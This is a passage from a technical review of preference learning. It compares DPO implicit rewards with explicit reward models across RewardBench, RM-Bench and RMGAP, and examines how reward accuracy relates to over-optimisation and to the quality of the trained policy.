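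$$\text{loss}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The table shows this calculation for $\beta=0.1$. The last column is the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response, computed from the policy's rewards at that point using the Bradley-Terry model.

| Reference log-ratio against the chosen response | Loss at which the ranking changes | Implied preference for the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
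| −10 | 1.313 | 27% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. If the reference model favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of 10, the loss has to fall to 0.313 before the policy ranks the pair correctly. If the log-ratio is 50, the loss has to fall to 0.007. If the reference model already favours the chosen response by 10, the loss could almost double before the policy ranks the pair incorrectly.

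The last column suggests that some rankings should not flip. To correct a pair with a log-ratio of 50, the policy has to assign its label a probability of 99.3%. If only three in four annotators would agree with the label, a well-calibrated policy stops at a reward margin of 1.1 and leaves the likelihoods in the wrong order. A DPO policy that has learned the preferences correctly can therefore have a low ranking accuracy.

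IPO has a similar problem because its loss is minimised at a fixed gap of $1/(2\tau)$ between the log-ratios. With $\tau=0.1$, the target gap is 5, so if the chosen response's log-probability starts 10 below the rejected response's, it is still 5 below when the IPO loss reaches zero.

To see how often rankings flip in practice, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO, using three seeds for each. For 1,000 training pairs, they tracked whether the reference model and the current policy ranked each pair correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss. Reward margins had been growing steadily, but mostly on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only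 much later, when the policy was overfitting.

The pairs with the largest deficits had much longer responses than the easy pairs. In the easy pairs, the chosen response also tended to be clearly better, so ambiguous labels may explain some of the failures to flip. The experiment used training pairs, so it does not test generalisation, but it shows why the released DPO models could have learned from their data and still rank responses by likelihood much as their starting models did.

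### How RewardBench scores DPO models

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) scored more than 80 released models on reward accuracy. Each of its 2,985 pairs has a checkable reason for preferring the chosen response, such as a bug in the rejected code. For a DPO policy, the reward is the standard log-ratio between the policy and its reference model.

StableLM 2 12B Chat was the top DPO policy in the list of the 20 best open models, with an overall score of 77.4. The top explicit reward model, ArmoRM, scored 89.0.

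The difference was much larger on older test sets, which include HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs and the summarisation data. Explicit reward models in the top 20 scored 71% to 75% on these, and DPO policies 48% to 56%. These sets are the part of the benchmark closest to an ordinary held-out test of human preferences, and the implicit rewards did little better than guessing on them. Some explicit models had trained on the matching training sets, which would give them an advantage. The Starling reward models had not, and the larger one still scored 71%.

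That result does not settle how well log-ratio rewards can predict human choices. In Lin and colleagues' controlled experiments, DPO policies trained on HH-RLHF ranked more than 70% of its held-out pairs correctly. Many of the released policies were instead trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the public sets differed from their training data in both annotators and text.

### Leaving out the reference model

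Lambert and colleagues also scored 14 DPO models without a reference model, ranking responses by summed log-likelihood. This measures ranking accuracy instead of reward accuracy on the same pairs. All 14 averages fell, by 4.5 to 18.0 points. The table shows the change in points in each category for four of the models. These averages are higher than the overall scores above, which also include the older test sets.

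| Policy | With reference | Without | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2% | 64.2% | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 78.8% | 62.9% | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4% | 64.5% | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3% | 66.8% | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Reasoning scores are the exception. Across the 14 models, they fell by at most 1.6 points and rose by up to 13.7. Many of the reasoning pairs are two versions of a program that differ by one or two tokens, so length cannot distort the comparison much. A model that writes good code probably also assigns the correct version a higher likelihood, with or without preference training.

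Using the wrong reference model can be worse than using none. When Lambert and colleagues substituted a similar but different base model, accuracy dropped to about chance. The invented Pair A from earlier shows how this can happen. The policy's log-likelihoods were −120 for the chosen response and −70 for the rejected one, and the true reference model's were −125 and −72, which gives log-ratios of 5 and 2. If an evaluator instead uses a model whose log-likelihoods are −118 and −75, the log-ratios become −2 and 5, and the ranking reverses. The difference between two separately trained models can easily be larger than the change DPO made.

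Evaluators cannot always tell which reference model is correct. According to Lambert and colleagues, the documentation for Mixtral and the Qwen chat models mentions DPO without naming the reference. Using the wrong reference might explain why the Qwen model in the table scored only 54% on ordinary chat with the assumed reference but 89% without it. But the same reference improved accuracy on hard chat and safety, so the evidence for a mismatch is mixed.

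When no reference model is available, *RM-Bench* sets the reference probability to 1 for every response. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a later method for testing reward models, does the same. This ranks responses by summed log-likelihood, so a table that mixes scores computed with and without a reference model compares different reward formulas as well as different models.

### RM-Bench and the effect of style

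In *RM-Bench*, DPO policies beat explicit reward models trained on the same data only when their rewards were computed with the reference model. The table gives average accuracy for the versions of Tülu 2 13B trained on each preference dataset.

| Training set | DPO with reference | Explicit reward | DPO without reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 60.1% | 54.4% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 56.9% | 53.6% |
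| Nectar | 58.8% | 54.1% | 44.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 57.5% | 52.2% | 47.8% |

Style can still distort these averages. RM-Bench has three versions of each chosen and rejected response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with formatting. It compares every chosen version with every rejected one. In "hard" comparisons, the rejected response has the more elaborate style; in "easy" ones, the chosen response does; and in "normal" ones, the styles match.

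After training on HH-RLHF, the DPO policy scored 53.6% on easy comparisons and 69.6% on hard ones, so it tended to favour shorter, plainer responses. The explicit model scored 69.2% on easy comparisons and 49.7% on hard ones, showing the opposite tendency. The policy's hard score is the highest of any model in the paper, but it reflects this stylistic bias as well as the policy's ability to detect errors.

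The DPO policies also led on the normal comparisons, which are fairer, for all four training sets. Their leads were small after training on HH-RLHF and StackExchange (1.6 and 2.7 points) and larger for Chatbot Arena and Nectar (6.0 and 8.8 points), so style bias alone does not explain the result. However, several explicit reward models trained on other data did better than any of these policies. The best, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, while the best DPO policy of any kind, SOLAR 10.7B Instruct, averaged 64.8%.

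### RMGAP and newer reward models

Zhou and Li's RMGAP benchmark, from May 2026, removes the benefit of favouring one style. Each item has four responses in different styles and a set of prompts for each style, so every response is the right answer to some prompts and a wrong answer to others. A reward that ranked the four responses in the same order for every prompt would get exactly half the pairs right and pick the best of the four a quarter of the time.

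The table shows pair accuracy and best-of-four accuracy (which the paper calls best-of-N). Both DPO scores use the log-ratio to the model before DPO.

| Model | Type of reward | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Discounted log-likelihood | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | Log-ratio | 55.4% | 31.1% |
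| Zephyr-7B-Beta | Log-ratio | 54.5% | 29.9% |

The two DPO policies score only about 5 points above a reward that ignores the requested style. But they rank the four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a request 56% and 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the Skywork model. Random rankings would almost never match across all three wordings, so the policies' rankings seem consistent but depend too little on what the prompt asks for.

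The Qwen model in the third row does better without a reference model. Its score sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, with each token counting 7% less than the one before, so the opening of the response matters most. A likelihood directly measures how well a response fits the prompt. The log-ratio subtracts the reference model's log-probability. If the prompt asks for a terse legal definition, an instruction-following reference model may already favour a terse answer, and the subtraction would then remove some of that preference from the score. This could explain why a likelihood works well on RMGAP, although it worked badly on most of RewardBench. The models also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring formula.

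*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adds little evidence on implicit rewards. It uses mostly new human-written prompts and, in all but one category, tests whether a reward ranks the one correct response first out of four. It evaluated more than 100 models, and leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Its table of 21 leading models, with scores from 72.5 to 84.1, contains explicit reward models and language models prompted as judges, but no DPO policy scored by its log-ratio. DPO policies may have scored lower, or few people may now submit them as reward models.

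### What varies between released models

Skywork's model and Tülu 3's DPO policy score 14.6 points apart on RMGAP, but they differ in base model, training data and objective. The gap between the policy and Tülu 3's own reward model, which shares its base, is 7.3 points. The other 7.3 points separate two explicit reward models, Skywork's and Tülu 3's, so they cannot come from the difference between implicit and explicit rewards. Even the comparison within Tülu 3 does not isolate the effect of reward type, because models with the same base can still learn from different preference pairs.

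Small changes in data can matter as much as the type of reward. The alpha and beta versions of Zephyr 7B differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, yet Lambert and colleagues found RewardBench safety scores of 74.3% for alpha and 61.0% for beta. Five models of about 7 billion parameters, with different bases and earlier training, all finished with DPO on UltraFeedback, and their overall scores ranged from 66.4 to 73.4. Size had a less consistent effect. Tülu 2's DPO models scored 71.7 at 7 billion parameters and 76.1 at 70 billion, while Qwen1.5's 72-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than its 7-billion one.

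Developers also commonly train explicit reward models for one epoch and DPO policies for longer. They release reward models to score responses and DPO policies to write them, so a DPO policy with a mediocre implicit reward may still write good responses.

The surveys also include almost no variety in reward formulas. Their implicit rewards come from DPO policies and use the log-ratio, or likelihood when the reference model is missing. They therefore do not test whether SimPO's average log-likelihood generalises better than DPO's reward. Scoring a DPO policy by likelihood is a poor substitute, because DPO does not train the policy to rank responses that way.

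Uncertainty about the reference model is easier to investigate than these other differences. DPO penalises divergence from the true reference, so text sampled from the policy should usually have a smaller average log-ratio to that model than to an unrelated one. Evaluators could compare the plausible candidates this way before scoring any pairs. The check could rule out a badly mismatched model, but it would not prove which one the developers used.

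## Whether reward accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model

Studies of trained policies give little evidence that a DPO policy writes better responses when its reward accuracy rises, except early in training. A reward can also be used to score responses that a policy then learns from. More accurate rewards tend to train better policies this way, but two equally accurate rewards can have very different effects. Nearly all the studies of this second use tested explicit reward models.

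### Ranking a pair correctly without writing the better response

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the preference data compare two of them. The table gives each response's probability under the reference model and under two policies that training could produce.

| Response | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
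| Third | 0.4 | 0.969 | 0.07 |

Both policies make the chosen response 30 times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss on the pair and both rank it correctly, by log-ratio or by likelihood. Policy B writes the chosen response 90% of the time. Policy A writes it 3% of the time, down from 30% before training, and nearly always writes the third response. Training could have made policy A much better or much worse, depending on the quality of that third response, which no annotator has judged.

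Policy A's implicit reward is highest for the third response, which is also the one the policy is most likely to generate. With $\beta=1$, the reward is −2.3 for the chosen response, −5.7 for the rejected one and 0.9 for the third. A test pair comparing the third response with the chosen one could expose the mistake, but an ordinary held-out set is unlikely to contain such a pair, because its responses usually come from other models. Obtaining one would require sampling from the trained policy and labelling the results.

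A loss with an extra likelihood term, such as CPO's, does distinguish the two policies. The chosen response has a log-likelihood of −3.5 under Policy A and −0.1 under Policy B, so the extra term gives B a lower loss.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, argue that real training has the same freedom. A preference dataset covers a tiny share of all possible responses, and the loss constrains only the differences in implicit reward between responses in the dataset. They trained a small recurrent network, which picks one of three actions at each step, on a single preference between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the two sequences in the pair became less likely.

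*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the log-probability of chosen responses also falls during training in language models. It fell in every experiment, across four preference datasets, and most steeply when the policy learned from a fixed set of pairs, as in ordinary DPO.

Some fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses is almost unavoidable when the reference model has already learned to imitate them. The chosen responses are then roughly samples from the reference model, and the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ over such samples is minus a KL divergence, so it is zero at the reference model and negative anywhere else. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the size of this fall on held-out data, the win rate rose at first and declined only after the fall passed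 a certain point, so a falling likelihood alone does not show that training has failed.

### Accuracy and win rate in trained policies

Tang and colleagues compared how well the same policies rank responses with how well they write them. They used four datasets: the summarisation data, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model relabelled all the pairs and later judged the results. The policies had 770 million parameters and were trained with the IPO loss, either offline on the fixed pairs or online. In online training, the current policy kept writing new pairs, and a smaller preference model, trained on the same fixed pairs, labelled them.

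The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly by log-ratio, while the online policies stayed slightly below 50%. Yet on 2,048 prompts, the online policies reached higher peak win rates against a strong baseline on all four datasets. High accuracy on these pairs was therefore not necessary for writing good responses. An online policy's training pairs change as it improves, so it is never trained to rank a fixed set.

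Tang and colleagues also found little correlation between accuracy and win rate among offline policies. Two features of the experiment may have hidden a real link. The accuracies come from training pairs, where memorisation can raise the score. Tang and colleagues also estimated accuracy during training from only 256 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. If the checkpoints' true accuracies varied by a similar amount, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.5.

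They also tested whether policies could rank pairs of their own responses, the kind of pair missing from the three-response example. No policy, online or offline, did significantly better than guessing at any point in training. An offline policy that ranks two-thirds of its training pairs correctly may therefore be unable to rank its own responses reliably.

The link between accuracy and win rate seems to depend on how far training has gone. Chen and colleagues tracked both in a Pythia 2.8B model during one epoch of DPO on HH-RLHF. They measured ranking accuracy, which uses likelihoods alone, and calculated the win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's responses to training prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still close to their starting values. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling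 then, so a developer could not have used it to tell when to stop training.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's influence by multiplying its part of the DPO loss by a factor between 0 and 2, where 1 gives ordinary DPO. They trained a policy for each of nine values. Ranking accuracy and win rate again moved together when the reference model had a strong influence, but diverged when it had little. Chen and colleagues suspect that making the margins too large damages writing ability that the model acquired in pretraining. Raising SimPO's target margin too far had a similar effect.

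Rafailov and colleagues ran the broadest test of this decline, which researchers call over-optimisation. An over-optimised policy keeps improving on the score it trains on while its real quality gets worse. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the summarisation data with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 then compared summaries from the 63 resulting policies with those in the dataset.

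For all three objectives, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With a weak KL penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after only a quarter of one epoch. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two, and the smallest model was the most prone. A formula from earlier work on explicit reward models described the curves well. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

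$$\text{win rate}\approx d\,(a-b\log d)$$

which peaks where $\log d=a/b-1$. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the results support the hump shape more than this particular formula.

Neither reward accuracy nor training loss showed where a policy was on this curve. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between implicit reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, the correlation disappeared.

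Length may be one of the features that policies rely on outside their training data. On the models' own responses to held-out prompts, length explained more of the implicit reward for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones. But adding a length penalty to the loss did not prevent over-optimisation.

Despite these results, accuracy can still help show whether a DPO run is learning. A run whose accuracy stays at 50% has probably learned nothing, and an early rise is a good sign. But to choose between checkpoints or values of $\beta$, a developer needs to sample responses and have them judged.

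### Accurate rewards as teachers

A reward can guide reinforcement learning, or it can improve a model's output without further training through best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model generates $n$ responses and the one with the highest reward is selected. The studies below use explicit reward models for both. The evidence on training with implicit rewards comes mainly from iterative DPO, where Lin and colleagues found that labelling preferences with an explicit reward model produced a better policy than labelling them with the implicit reward. The explicit model was also more accurate on unfamiliar data.

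Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a clear positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the model trained on it. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured how much optimising the substitute improved the true reward, as a share of the improvement from optimising the true reward directly.

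Substitute reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench pairs tended to produce better outcomes. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, though both correlations are fairly high.

Their results are less encouraging when accuracy is used to pick the best reward model. For each true reward, they took the most accurate substitute, found where its policy ranked among the nine, and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks. The score would be 1 if that policy always ranked first, 0.5 if it always ranked second, and 0.31 on average if the substitute were chosen at random. It was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO. The ten reward models differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained. Released reward models also differ in their biases, so accuracy may predict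 less about them.

A larger survey supports the result for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with downstream results for 113 reward models and found that the scores strongly predicted best-of-n performance. For reinforcement learning, they found that it was also important whether the reward model and the policy descend from the same family of models.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in reinforcement learning where the more accurate reward model also trained better policies. Its reward models, called POLAR, first learn to recognise whether two responses came from the same model, and then learn human rankings. On held-out preferences, the 7-billion-parameter version was 5.8 points more accurate on average than WorldPM, a reward model ten times its size. The table gives the policies'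 average scores on 20 benchmarks after PPO training.

| Reward model | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.5 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| WorldPM 72B | 60.5 | 49.6 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| POLAR 1.8B | 62.6 | 52.7 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| POLAR 7B | 63.2 | 56.3 | 60.9 | 70.5 |

Accuracy may not fully explain POLAR's results. During training, POLAR compares each response with a reference answer, which ordinary reward models do not receive. The two POLAR models also had similar accuracy on held-out preferences, but the larger one trained better policies in all four cases, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. When Dou and colleagues skipped the first training stage, the reward models still did well on preferences, but the InternLM3 policies trained with them scored 2.4 to 3.2 points lower.

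### How much of a high score is real

A simple model shows why accuracy should matter. Wen and colleagues suppose that the substitute reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ for the true reward and $\sigma_z$ for the noise. The accuracy on random pairs is then

$$\frac12+\frac{\arctan(\sigma_r/\sigma_z)}{180^\circ}$$

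If a response scores 1 point above average on the substitute, its expected true reward is only $\sigma_r^2/(\sigma_r^2+\sigma_z^2)$ points above average, because some of its high score comes from the substitute's error. When the two standard deviations are equal, accuracy is 75% and half of the 1-point lead is real. About 90% of the lead is real at 90% accuracy, and only about 10% at 60% accuracy.

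In this model, accuracy determines how much an optimiser can gain, and stronger selection never lowers the true reward. Real reward models do not always behave this way. Wen and colleagues found combinations with similar accuracy in which stronger best-of-n selection barely reduced the true reward in one case and clearly reduced it in another. Errors that depend on the response could cause this. For example, if a reward overvalues a particular style, the highest-scoring responses will tend to have that style.

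The amount of preference data also limits how far a policy can usefully follow a reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive an approximate rule for the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons, when the policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point:

$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the data's part of this limit by only 12%. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, moving the policy further gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. A reward with the same accuracy can therefore work well for a short training run and poorly for a longer one. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and substitute models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained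 97% to 99% of the variation in gains.

### Why equally accurate rewards teach differently

Suppose a policy writes a good response and a bad one equally often. One reward model gives them rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both rank the pair correctly. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, each response has its own adjustable score, which rises at a rate equal to the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The good response's score therefore rises at a rate of 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.25 with the second, which is 50 times as fast.

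Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved the general result behind this example, that rewards with little spread make training slow. The relevant variance is across the policy's responses to a single prompt. Multiplying all the rewards by 50 would solve the problem in the example, but it would not help much with a reward model whose scores vary widely between prompts and hardly at all between one policy's responses to the same prompt.

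The variance depends on which responses the policy generates, so the same reward can train one policy quickly and another slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* confirmed in experiments that a more accurate reward model is not always better for training, and that a reward model that works well for one language model can work poorly for another. The theorem concerns only the reward's values, so it should also apply to implicit rewards.

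Some ranking errors can even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five responses. The best has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.05. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and three bad ones with rewards of −1 share the remaining probability. The policy's average reward is 0, so by the same rule the best response's score rises at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.40. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and stalls there for a long time.

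Suppose a faulty reward model also gives the mediocre response −1. Its accuracy is 79%, counting ties as half correct, compared with 100% for the correct reward. The average reward is now −0.9, so the best response's score rises at a rate of 0.095 while the mediocre one's falls. In Shang and colleagues' simulations, the policy then moved straight to the best response. They proved that the delay caused by the correct reward can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. The proof assumes a very simple policy and a single prompt, but it shows that a more accurate reward model does not always make the policy learn faster.

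### Which prompts the test uses

Shang and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy of real reward models predicts how much they improve the models they train. They trained four small language models with reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, using 13 released reward models as teachers, with three runs for each combination. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true rewards and relabelled the test pairs. They measured each teacher's accuracy on pairs from the training prompts and on RewardBench 2. The published results give these rank correlations between accuracy and the gain in true reward.

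| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Accuracy on the training prompts was a weak predictor of the trained model's quality, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse one for every policy. With 13 reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 in magnitude to be distinguishable from chance, and only the −0.9 correlation does. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 accuracy (74%) produced the smallest gain for OLMo, while the two with the lowest (39% and 47%) produced the largest gains. ArmoRM labelled both tests, so different labelling standards cannot explain why RewardBench 2 accuracy was the worse predictor.

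The same reward model can help one policy and damage another. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 83% of the pairs from the training prompts correctly. By true reward, it was the best of the 13 teachers for OLMo and the worst for Llama-3.2-3B, though it still helped. It severely damaged the other two policies. After training, Llama-3.2-1B won only 0.9% of comparisons with its own starting version, and Qwen won 19%. The reward model's accuracy was the same for all four policies, so no accuracy threshold could have separated the policies it helped from those it damaged.

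To take the policy into account, Shang and colleagues also counted a pair as correct when the rejected response scored below the policy's average reward, because training is unlikely to make such a response more common. This modified accuracy generally correlated better with the gains, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

Wen and colleagues found that in best-of-n sampling, accuracy predicts the outcome better when the test pairs are of the same type as the prompts used to measure the outcome. The outcome on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code pairs. Under PPO, matching the category did not help consistently, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the responses to others. Rewriting a larger share of the test prompts steadily weakened the correlation under PPO. Taking the test responses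 from the policy itself made no consistent difference.

The poor results for RewardBench 2 are compatible with the strong link that Malik and colleagues reported, because they measured it for best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, so the reward only has to rank responses that the model already writes. In reinforcement learning, the responses change during training, so an accuracy measured beforehand may no longer apply. Tang and colleagues found that the preference model that labelled their online pairs became less accurate as the policy moved further from the original data.
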